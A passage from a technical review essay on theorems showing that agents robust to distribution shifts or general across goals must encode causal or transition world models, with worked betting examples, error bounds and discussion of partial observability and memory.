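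Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, likewise notes that the theorem leaves open whether or how the agent represents the model. Levine also lists extracting the model as an open problem, because the known procedure needs an unlimited number of exact queries. *What Capable Agents Must Know* adds that the result depends on a worst-case bound on regret and on deterministic policies, and that the recovered model covers interventions but not counterfactuals. The model can predict how many patients would have Y if X disappeared, but not whether a particular patient with both diseases would have avoided Y without X.

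Even so, this model is far less trivial than Conant and Ashby's. An agent that always takes the same action can't satisfy the premise, and the reconstruction yields numbers that an observer can compare with the world. Richens and Everitt describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes nearly everything that control theorists study. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the conclusion holds without this assumption. "Mediation" means that the decision affects the utility through the environment. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it scores points for wet grass but loses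 some for using water.

The workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* describes an algorithm called LearnCID. The algorithm starts from the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards. To test whether B is a cause of A, it fixes the values of the variables that are not on the path from A to the utility, finds the switching point for each value of B, and solves for the probability of A. If the probability changes with B, there is an arrow from B to A.

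In the worked example, the decision affects B, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches A and 0 otherwise. With B forced to 0, the best decision switches at q = 5/7, which gives a probability of 0.7 that A is 0. With B forced to 1, that probability is 0.1. Since the probability changes with the value forced on B, B is a cause of A. Forcing B also stops the decision from influencing A through B, so the switching argument still works.

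The algorithm requires a good deal of prior knowledge and a perfect agent:

- The observer knows all the variables and the utility function, and no common cause is missing from the list.
- The task has one decision and one utility, and the decision affects the utility directly as well as through the environment.
- No single decision is best for every setting of the other variables that feed into the utility.
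- The agent's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions. The algorithm doesn't cover agents with some regret.
- The observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities.

The last condition requires the observer to already know much of what one would hope to recover. In the sprinkler example, the observer has to know in advance how wetness depends on the sprinkler and the rain. The algorithm then finds how the chance of rain depends on the month. An agent that runs a sprinkler well presumably knows what the sprinkler does, but this procedure can't extract that knowledge.

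Ceriscioli and Mohan partly solve this problem for tasks that unfold over time. They take two consecutive steps and treat the earlier action as another variable in the environment, which lets the algorithm recover that action's effect on the next state. However, the agent they consult chooses the best action for the current step's reward, whereas most agents plan further ahead. The rules of the environment must also stay the same over time. If both steps were days in the rainy season, the algorithm would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture.

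The same method works with several agents. If all agents except one robust agent follow fixed policies, the observer can treat the others' decisions as part of the environment and recover the causal model from the robust agent. The observer can then use that model to find the best policies for all the others.

Another obstacle is that the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 binary variables already have about a million joint settings. This doesn't weaken the proof that the information is present, but it rules out using the algorithm as it stands to inspect a large system.

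### When nobody announces the shift

Two papers from 2026 drop the announcement. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, the agent finds itself in one of several environments without being told which, and has only its own history to go on. Suppose that two of these environments call for different actions in the same state, and that every good policy is likely to pass through that state. If the agent's regret is low enough in both, its memory on reaching the state must differ between them. The threshold is

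½ × ρ × γᵀ × gap,

where ρ is the minimum probability that a good policy reaches the state, γᵀ is the discount on rewards at the latest time T it might arrive, and the gap is the cost of a wrong action there. If the agent is certain to arrive, the discount is 0.9 and a wrong action costs 1, any regret below 0.45 forces a difference in memory.

Removing the announcement gives a conclusion about something inside the agent, which Richens and Everitt's is not, but the conclusion is much weaker because it no longer guarantees most of the model. A single bit of memory is enough to tell two environments apart, and that bit need not describe either of them. To recover the effects of actions from memory, the paper has to add the premise that the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent could do on a rich set of test goals.

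*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one way for an agent to be robust to unannounced shifts. An agent with a causal model can keep a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred, and use that belief to plan. The paper doesn't show that every successful agent must work this way.

### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for Richens and Everitt's theorems.

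1. *What varies?* Any of the environment's variables, through any mixture of local interventions, however large. The goal stays the same.
2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* Yes. It gets a full description of each shift before it chooses a policy.
3. *How much error still counts as success?* A small regret, with the same limit for every shift. The error in the recovered model grows linearly with it.
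4. *What must the model describe?* The causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, apart from weak influences that the regret obscures.
5. *Where does the model sit?* In the map from descriptions of shifts to policies. The theorems don't show that the agent stores the model in any other form.

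## Agents that must reach many goals in one environment

Richens and Everitt's agent has a single goal and must cope with changes to its environment. A theorem can also consider an agent that must reach many goals in one fixed environment. Such an agent is closer to what people usually mean by a general-purpose machine.

### A summary made before the game begins

Wentworth's repaired theorem, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, uses variety of this kind. His regulator first sees some data X and stores a summary M. It then sees Y, which determines the game it has to play, and acts using only M and Y. The outcome also depends on the system's state S, and X gives evidence about S.

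Suppose a robot pulls a sticky drawer nine times and must later decide whether to bet that a tenth pull will open it. X is the record of the nine pulls, Y is the odds on offer, and S is the result of the tenth pull. If every rate of opening from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, then after k openings the chance that the tenth pull opens the drawer is (k + 1)/11. A robot that only faces even bets needs to store one bit, which records whether the drawer opened at least five times. A robot that may face any odds has to store k, because any two values of k call for different decisions at some odds. It doesn't need the order of the openings, so it only has to distinguish ten values of k instead of 512 possible records.

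Wentworth proves a general version of this. He calls a set of games sufficiently rich if any two different probability distributions over S require different play in at least one game. The least informative summary that allows optimal play in every game then corresponds one-to-one with the distribution P(S | X). Records that lead to different distributions need different summaries, because otherwise the regulator would play some game suboptimally. If two records lead to the same distribution, they must share a summary, since telling them apart would store information that no game requires.

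The regulator has to store this model, unlike Conant and Ashby's "model". The result also requires more conditions than theirs: optimal play, data that arrives before the game does, a rich set of games and a penalty for storing information. Without the penalty, the robot could keep the whole record of pulls and never work out the distribution from it. For trained systems, the penalty is the most doubtful condition, because ordinary training rewards performance and penalizes the information a network keeps little or not at all.

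Wentworth's regulator has to use the same summary for every game, just as a linear regulator in the internal model principle has to use the same controller for every nearby plant. If the robot could choose its summary after learning the odds, one bit would again be enough.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens, Everitt and two colleagues at Google DeepMind use a variety of goals to recover the rules of an environment. ICML published their theorem in July 2025 as *General agents need world models*, and the revised version of October 2025 is titled *General agents contain world models*.

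The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can reach any state from any other through some series of actions. There is no reward function. A world model here means a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

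The simplest goals require the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be arranged in a sequence, and a composite goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either completes a series of repair steps or eventually finds an engineer and raises the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

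The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success.

If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, a failure rate of 0.1 allows 45%. The theorem states that an observer can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with

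|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The table shows how the bound changes with each quantity.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 901 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

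The model's accuracy depends on both the agent's success rate and the depth of its goals. Even a perfect agent gives only an approximate model if its goals are shallow, whereas in Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem an agent with zero regret gave an exact one. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives as good a model as a much better agent if it maintains that rate on goals nine times as deep.

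The last row shows that the theorem is weak for rare events. The possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem does not require this agent to distinguish a fault that happens once in a hundred tries from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues accept this and say that imperfect agents need only learn fairly sparse models that cover the more common transitions.

### Fifty pulls on a drawer

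The proof is a procedure for inferring a probability from a series of bets. Suppose the observer wants to know P, the probability that pulling a drawer opens it.

1. The observer picks a number k and gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot can step left, then pull the drawer 50 times and have it open at most k times. Or it can step right, then pull the drawer 50 times and have it open more than k times.
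2. The robot's first step commits it to one alternative. It can always get back to the drawer for another pull, so only the number of openings is uncertain. That number follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and probability P.
3. The observer repeats the question with larger values of k. When k is small, a competent robot steps right. At some value k\* it switches to the left.
4. The switch happens near the median number of openings, so k\*/50 is an estimate of P.

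Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for reaching and pulling the drawer and one for the result. The first step plus 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101.

If P is 0.5, the drawer opens at most 24 times with probability 0.444 and more than 24 times with probability 0.556. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the less likely alternative only if its probability is at least 0.9 times that of the more likely one. Here the ratio is 0.8, so the robot must step right. At k = 25 the two probabilities swap, and the robot must step left. An observer who sees this switch and knows the failure rate can conclude that P lies between about 0.485 and 0.515.

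This is much tighter than the 0.075 from the theorem, because the theorem uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and so is loose for this one. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.9, the same calculation gives a P between about 0.40 and 0.60.

The observer recovers the whole model by going through every combination of state, action and outcome. The proof requires the agent to perform well only on these bets, not on every goal of the same depth.

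Bets of this kind also prevent the agent from replacing a model with feedback. A high-gain controller needs no model because it can keep correcting its errors, but the robot can't correct a bad bet, since its first step rules out one alternative before it has pulled the drawer. If it could pull the drawer a thousand times before betting, it could start with no information about P and still do well. The theorem therefore applies to agents that already have their skills when they are given a goal. Richens and colleagues point out that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent will need to do some of its learning during the task.

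### Recovering a model from an agent that sometimes fails

For their experiment, Richens and colleagues used simpler bets with weaker guarantees. The agent chooses between a run of n successes and a run of k failures. If the drawer opens with probability 0.8, 50 openings in a row are slightly more likely than 7 failures in a row but less likely than 6. The switch at k = 7 gives an estimate of 0.81. (If failure is the likelier result, the long run consists of failures.)

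The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. Each agent took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what it saw and planned with that model. The recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices. However long they trained, all agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

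The procedure still worked. With bets of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Deeper bets reduced the error at first but then made little difference. For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and then only to 0.031 at depth 600.

The remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the procedure. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give about 100 tries of each. The observed frequency of an event with probability 0.2 is then off by about 0.03 on average, compared with about 0.13 after 5 tries. The procedure seems to have recovered what each agent had learned, including its mistakes.

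The experimenters had built a model into every agent, so this is good evidence that an agent can violate the theorem's worst-case premise and still reveal its model, but not that training produces one.

### Goals that end after one step

At depth 1 the theorem's bound is useless. Richens and colleagues proved that this reflects a fact about short-sighted agents rather than a weakness in their proof. Their second theorem shows that even if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", its policy gives no bound on any transition probability.

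Suppose that the robot can pull or push the drawer, and its goal is to have the drawer open at the next step. If an optimal robot pulls, pulling must be at least as likely to work as pushing. But we can't infer the two probabilities from that choice, since they could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

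The depth of the goals therefore matters, not their number. An environment with 20 states has over a million sets of target states, and an agent can be optimal for all of them without a world model. In Wentworth's terms, these games are not rich enough because they only compare one action with another. Deeper goals let the observer compare a single probability with a graded scale, as the odds do in the betting example.

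### The information in a policy for a single reward

Most trained systems have one reward function rather than a large family of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate that the optimal policy for a single reward function contains exactly n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions.

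The calculation assumes that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. By this symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, since ties occur only in a set of environments with zero volume. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. The logarithm of that factor, n log m, is the information gained about the environment.

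The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, an average or a total over a fixed time. It covers only optimal policies without memory or randomness.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries 20 log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition parameters, about 41 for each bit. Policies for different rewards may carry different information, but k of them carry at most k times 46 bits together, so an observer would need at least 41 to collect even one bit per parameter. An agent can therefore be optimal for one reward while knowing almost nothing about its environment, but it must know more to reach many goals.

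These bits concern which action is best in each state and need not determine any probability. This is why the result can hold even for rewards that end after one step, provided the agent might start in any state. An optimal short-sighted policy rules out every environment in which another action would have been better in some state, but each individual probability can still take almost any value.

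A policy that takes the same action everywhere also carries 46 bits of information about the system's rules, which is what Harwood and colleagues measure. This is consistent with the deep cellar, where a constant action carried no information about the weather, because the weather is a state of the system. An observer who learns that leaving the cellar alone is always best has still learned something about the cellar's rules.

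### Systems that are good at only some things

A real agent usually falls between an optimiser of one reward and an agent that can reach any goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that a single failure rate for all goals misdescribes such an agent. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal policy without memory or randomness exceeds that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one.

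A small shortfall can compound over a long sequence. An agent that has 95% of the best possible chance at one task has about 8% of the best possible chance of completing it 50 times in a row. Few agents could therefore keep the same failure rate at every depth, which limits the claim that any failure rate below 1 gives an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. The theorem about general agents still holds, because it needs the failure rate to hold only for goals up to a chosen depth.

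Lu and colleagues therefore take one transition at a time. If the agent bets well on a given transition, with a failure rate δ below one half, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.008, compared with 0.071 from the general bound. The advantage depends on a low failure rate, because the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. At δ = 0.1 the bound can't go below 0.031.

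An agent's behaviour is also provably a poor guide to its environment where the agent performs badly. For example, a robot might bet on "at most k openings" of a drawer for every k. This robot is incompetent if the drawer opens half the time, but perfect if the drawer never opens. An observer who assumed the robot was competent would recover a model in which the drawer never opens. If the drawer in fact opened half the time, the observer could not detect the mistake from the robot's choices.

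In one simulation, an agent with limited experience had to navigate a maze of 625 cells. It took nearly the shortest route when a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed.

To decide whether the agent's bets on a transition are good enough, the examiner needs the true probability or a reliable estimate of it. The test can therefore confirm that an agent's model is right about something the examiner already understands, but the examiner can't use it to learn about an environment that only the agent understands.

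These results predict that a specialised system will have accurate information about some parts of its environment and possibly none about others. For example, the policy of a warehouse robot that handles drawers well under many different goals must contain accurate information about drawers, but may contain none about stairs. Finding no general world model in such a system would therefore be unsurprising, and would not be a reason to think the system is weak at its own job.

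### A model in the policy and a model in use

The conclusion about general agents depends heavily on goals that amount to bets, such as opening a drawer at most 24 times in 50 pulls. Nobody trains a robot to do that, and a robot could be excellent at household tasks while misjudging such odds. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural. In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues write the goals in a logical language that they call the natural choice for expressing instructions in reinforcement learning and planning. They add that researchers have already built agents that follow new instructions in this language, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably support the same conclusion. The last point matters most, but it remains a conjecture. A proof that started from tasks people train agents to do would be much more persuasive.

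The simpler bets are also impractical to check by watching for successes. With a drawer that opens 80% of the time, the agent must choose correctly between two runs that each happen about once in 70,000 tries.

The agent also sees the full state of its environment and acts without randomness. Two papers relax these assumptions: *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*.

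Even with natural goals and a partial view, the more basic questions of how an agent uses its world model and what form the model takes would remain open. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Harwood and colleagues similarly say nothing about the form a model must take.

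The counterpart here to the doctor's memorised list of rules is a table that gives the right first step for each question. An agent using this table would pass the whole recovery procedure. With 20 states and 5 actions, the table would have 100,000 entries, one for each of 50 bets on each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome.

The table would fail on other goals, though. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. An agent of limited size that did well on all of them could not have memorised the answers, and a stored model with a planner would be an obvious alternative. This is probably the best argument that general agents use their models. But it requires a limit on the agent's size, which Altair suggested as a way to exclude look-up tables, and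 the theorem has no such limit.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that the activations of any sufficiently general agent's network must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. They are right that the information must be there, but it doesn't follow that a simple probe could find it, because the proof recovers the model only by offering the agent a long series of bets.

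Researchers who look for models inside networks often also alter a representation to see whether the behaviour changes to match. If it does, that is direct evidence that the network uses the representation. They may also find models that the bets would not reveal, because an agent with an accurate model and a poor planner would bet badly, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* comes closer to Wentworth's stored summary, because its second theorem recovers the effects of actions from the agent's memory and so locates the model there. For a given action, the value of each test goal equals the average of some test function over the next state. The better the memory predicts these values, the more accurate the recovery. But the theorem assumes almost what it concludes, since a memory that predicts the average of every test function over the next state already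 predicts the next state.

### Why new environments demand more than new goals

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an old one. Suppose the state has two variables, X and Y, and X causes Y within the same time step. An agent can be optimal for every goal by planning with the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each combination of X and Y after each action. But in almost all cases, those probabilities are equally consistent with X causing Y and Y causing X.

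For example, suppose a drawer has a lamp that lights up at the moment the latch releases. Either the current through the lamp releases the latch, or the latch switches on the lamp. A robot that only has to reach goals with this drawer doesn't need to know which, but a robot that has to open the drawer after someone has removed the bulb does. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem describes the second kind of robot.

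The comparison is loose because the 2024 theorem excludes actions that affect the environment, whereas the 2025 theorem concerns only such actions. The transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, since they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge a general agent needs. They suggest that different abilities may require different levels of it, as in Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks questions about observation, intervention and counterfactuals.

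### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for the theorem about general agents.

1. *What varies?* The goal. The environment's transition probabilities stay fixed.
2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* Yes. The agent gets a full description of each goal before it acts.
3. *How much error still counts as success?* Any failure rate below 1, relative to the best possible agent, on goals up to a given depth. The recovered model is more accurate if the failure rate is lower or the goals are deeper.
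4. *What must the model describe?* The probability of each result of each action in each state, although the guarantee is weak for rare results. It need not describe which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.
5. *Where does the model sit?* In the map from goals to actions. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores or uses it. In Wentworth's repaired theorem, the model is in the memory that links the two rounds of data.

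## Agents that see only part of the state, or choose actions at random

The theorem about general agents assumes the agent always sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Few trained systems meet both conditions. A robot can't see the latch behind a drawer front, and many training methods produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action. Two papers from 2026 drop both assumptions. One defines success by what the agent observes and the other by states the agent may never see, and this choice determines what an observer can recover.

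### Two mechanisms behind one drawer

Suppose that a drawer opens on half of all pulls. A sticky runner could cause this, with a single state in which each pull has a 0.5 probability of success. A hidden latch that springs to a random position before each pull could also cause it. The latch has two states, and the pull always works when it is off and always fails when it is on. A robot that sees only whether the drawer opens gets the same statistics from both mechanisms, whatever it does.

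In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) describe the general case, in which an agent interacts with the world only through an interface, the statistical relation between its actions and the outcomes that follow. Many hidden mechanisms can generate the same interface, and no agent, however capable, can tell those mechanisms apart.

A theorem about what such an agent learns from its observations can therefore guarantee predictions of future observations but not a model of the hidden states, because the predictions are the same for every mechanism behind the interface. Under one of Zhu's definitions, a world model predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, without describing the underlying state.

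Aran Nayebi takes this approach in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (UAI conference, August 2026). In the fully observed proof, the robot's choice between two alternatives depended on a single transition probability. When the state is hidden, the choice depends on a mixture over all the states the robot might be in, so the earlier recovery argument fails.

### The cost of a wrong bet

A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observations that count as success, such as "pull once, and the drawer opens". Let p be the probability that the test succeeds after a given history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The *margin* m is the distance between p and ½. Tests with success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 both have a margin of 0.25.

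Each test becomes a bet in which the agent reports "yes" or "no", carries out the prescribed actions, and wins if the report was right. The report does not affect the environment. Nayebi's central inequality follows in four steps.

1. The better answer wins with probability ½ + m, and the worse one with probability ½ − m.
2. An agent that gives the worse answer with probability w wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw.
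3. Regret is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible result, so it equals 2mw/(½ + m), or w × 4m/(1 + 2m).
4. The last factor grows with m. On any test with a margin of at least γ, a certain wrong answer therefore costs at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

Averaging over histories and tests gives

P(margin at least γ and wrong bet) ≤ average regret / c(γ).

For a margin of 0.25, c is 2/3, so an average regret of 0.02 allows at most 3% wrong bets. This is a share of all bets, including those with smaller margins. If only half of the tests have a margin of 0.25 or more, the agent may get up to 6% of those wrong, and if only a tenth do, up to 30%.

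The argument covers agents that act at random, because w can be any probability. It also puts no limit on the agent's worst case. But it hardly constrains the agent's choices on bets that are close to coin flips. An agent that chooses wrongly on every bet with a margin of 0.01 has a regret of only 0.04 on those bets.

Low regret is also uninformative if the right answer is nearly always the same. Suppose "yes" is certain to be right on 98% of tests and certain to be wrong on the others. An agent that always reports "yes" has an average regret of 0.02, which is within the 3% limit, even though it can't tell the two kinds of test apart. Nayebi therefore assumes that the tests include confident cases on both sides. If the right answer is a confident "no" on more than 3% of the tests, an agent that always reports "yes" exceeds the limit.

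### Bets that reveal probabilities

An agent can bet optimally by knowing which outcomes are more likely, without knowing how likely they are. Suppose that a lamp beside the drawer is about to light up, green with probability r greater than ½ and red otherwise, and then keep that colour whatever the robot does. Every future is either all green or all red, so the best answer to any bet is "yes" exactly when an all-green future counts as success. The best answers are the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi uses an environment of this form to prove that even perfect answers to every yes-or-no bet may leave the probabilities unknown.

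In the fully observed theorem, the robot could return to the drawer, and the number of openings in 50 pulls gave a graded scale. Here a second look at the lamp adds nothing, and the robot can't go back to the moment before the lamp lit up. Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment can be reset, so an observer can recreate a history and probe the agent again. They conclude that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how its observations develop. The resets can be inexact. Accepting histories that lead to approximately the right belief adds a small error but greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

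Nayebi changes the bets instead. The agent now chooses between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. If it knows p, it prefers the test when λ is below p and the ticket when λ is above p. The observer offers K evenly spaced values of λ and estimates p as the average probability with which the agent chooses the test. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

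2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

| Average regret | Number of thresholds K | Limit on the root-mean-square error in p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.045 |

The first row is the yes-or-no bet again. At a regret of 0.02, going from 10 thresholds to 100 hardly helps, and this isn't just a weakness of the proof. If p is 0.5, an agent that keeps choosing the test until λ reaches 0.65 has an average regret of just under 0.02, because it errs on only 15% of thresholds and each error adds little regret. If its regret had to stay below 0.02 at every threshold, it would have to switch by about 0.51. Bounding the average regret instead of the worst case makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it makes the result much less precise.

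This method recovers the probability of one test after one history at a time. Nayebi also gives conditions for recovering a compact rule that updates the predictions after each action and observation. The main condition is that the predictions for longer tests are fixed linear functions of the predictions for a finite set of core tests. The guarantee then requires very low regret. With five core tests, five actions and five observations, the average regret must be below about 0.0002 even in a favourable case.

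### Histories that a memory must keep apart

Nayebi's theorem about memory gives a more definite conclusion about the agent's internals. Suppose the robot saw someone turn the drawer's key an hour ago. A left turn unlocked the drawer, so a pull opens it with probability 0.75. A right turn locked it, but the lock is weak, so a pull still opens it with probability 0.25. The closed drawer looks the same in both cases, so the robot has to remember which way the key turned.

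Now suppose that the robot's memory is in the same state after both histories. It then reports "yes" with the same probability q after each. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, which averages to ½ whatever q is. A wrong bet costs at least c(γ), so the average regret on these cases is at least c(γ)/2, or 1/3 for a margin of 0.25. If such cases make up half of the total probability, then

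average regret ≥ ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.17,

even if the robot answers everything else perfectly. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) finds a similar floor for a memory with a fixed number of states. Such a memory causes some error even if the agent has nothing left to learn.

The theorem compares histories, because memory can help only if the past contained a clue. If the robot never saw the key turn, its history is the same whether the drawer is locked or unlocked, so no memory could distinguish the two cases. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, cite Nayebi's work and calculate the loss that remains when the history can't settle the question. Suppose the drawer is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. The robot loses 1 if it fetches the key and the drawer is unlocked, and 3 if it doesn't fetch the key and the drawer is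 locked. Its best policy is always to fetch the key, for an average loss of 0.5, whereas a robot that could see the lock would lose nothing. Meng and colleagues prove that this remaining loss is zero exactly when a single action is best in every state the agent might be in. Nayebi's regret leaves this loss out, because it compares the agent with the best bet that the history allows.

The memory has to distinguish certain histories, but it doesn't have to turn them into beliefs. A complete recording of everything the robot has seen and done distinguishes every history, so it always satisfies the theorem. It also meets the formal definition of a world model that Rosas and colleagues use, and they compare it to Funes, the Borges character who can't forget. An AI system that can reread its whole transcript may therefore store no summary of its situation and compute each prediction only when it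 needs it.

Nayebi gets a stronger conclusion by adding a minimality condition. If two agents have vanishing regret on a suitable set of tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, their memories are the same up to relabelling. Like the penalty on stored information in Wentworth's repaired theorem, this condition excludes unnecessary memory, and there is little reason to expect either from ordinary training.

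### Tracking the current regime

An environment may also switch between regimes. Suppose a household locks its drawers whenever guests are staying. The right answer to "Pull once, and the drawer opens" is then a confident "no" when there are guests and a confident "yes" when there aren't. By the memory theorem, a robot with low regret must usually have different memories in the two regimes when such a test comes up. With a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.02, its memory can fail to distinguish them in at most 6% of cases.

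Nobody tells the robot which regime it is in, so the change is unannounced, as in the internal model principle. But the robot only has to remember whether there are guests, while a linear regulator has to reproduce the dynamics of its disturbances.

Nayebi compares regime-tracking variables to emotions, which adjust attention and behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't claim that the agent has experiences. The comparison goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't show that the agent has a single lasting variable with broad influence. A robot that replayed a recording of the past week before each bet would also satisfy the theorem.

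### Interventions but not counterfactuals

Nayebi also weakens the premises of the theorem for agents that see the full state. On bets like the one about 50 pulls, low average regret is enough for an observer to recover approximate transition probabilities, even if the agent chooses actions at random. The error bound falls as the goals get deeper, but not to zero. An agent could lose every bet about one transition in 50 and still have average regret of at most 0.02.

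If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered probabilities describe what would happen if someone made the robot take that action. They generally don't settle what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a drawer opens half the time when the robot pulls it and half the time when the robot pushes it. In one design, a hidden catch is either free, so that both actions work, or jammed, so that neither does. In another, the catch always blocks exactly one action. Someone who knew both probabilities perfectly still couldn't tell which design the drawer had.

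Suppose the robot pulls and the drawer opens. A push would also have worked in the first design, but not in the second. To answer the counterfactual question of whether a push would have worked, an agent needs to know how the same hidden circumstances affect both actions. Deterministic environments are an exception, because their transition rules already give the result of every action.

### Goals about states the agent can't see

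Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem about general agents more directly in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The premise is again that the agent's failure rate stays within a limit for every goal up to a given depth, rather than only on average.

The first extension covers agents that act at random. The failure rate now has to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a fair coin on every bet achieves at least half of the best possible success rate while revealing nothing about the environment. The limit on the recovered model's error also rises, from 0.075 to 0.12 for a transition probability of 0.5, goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1. The limit still goes to zero as the goals get deeper.

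The second extension covers agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. Even a blindfolded robot must know the hidden dynamics, because the goals refer to the true states whether or not the robot can see them. In the bet on 50 pulls, for instance, the robot's only real decision is which side to take, and that depends on how likely the drawer is to open. It can then move at random, because it will eventually pull the drawer 50 times and there is no penalty for delay, though it may succeed without ever finding out that it has.

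This premise can require knowledge that the agent could never get from its own observations. In the example of the drawer with two possible mechanisms, a goal could refer to the position of the latch, which the robot never sees. To do well on such goals, the robot would need information from its designer, or training in which someone who could see the latch scored its attempts.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on how the goals are written. If the goals refer only to observations and all states look the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer can't recover them. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases and notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

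Cifuentes also assumes a less general agent. A goal such as "at most 24 openings" has a huge number of alternatives, one for each order in which the openings could occur. For deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as the run of openings or run of failures that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment. The number of goals of a given depth is then exponential in the depth instead of doubly exponential. The error also shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n, but the bets are no more natural.

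### Is average regret a realistic condition?

A limit on average regret is much easier to satisfy than a worst-case limit, because a few complete failures, like those of the agents that Richens and colleagues tested, don't rule out a low average. An examiner can also estimate the average by sampling tests, whereas checking a worst-case limit this way would mean trying every goal, which nobody can do.

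However, the examiner can't measure regret just by counting wins. Suppose a robot wins 70% of its bets. If the best possible agent would win 71%, the robot's regret is about 0.014. If the history fully determines every outcome, the best possible agent would win every bet, and the robot's regret is 0.3. The examiner therefore has to know how predictable the environment is, which is feasible in a simulator but hard elsewhere.

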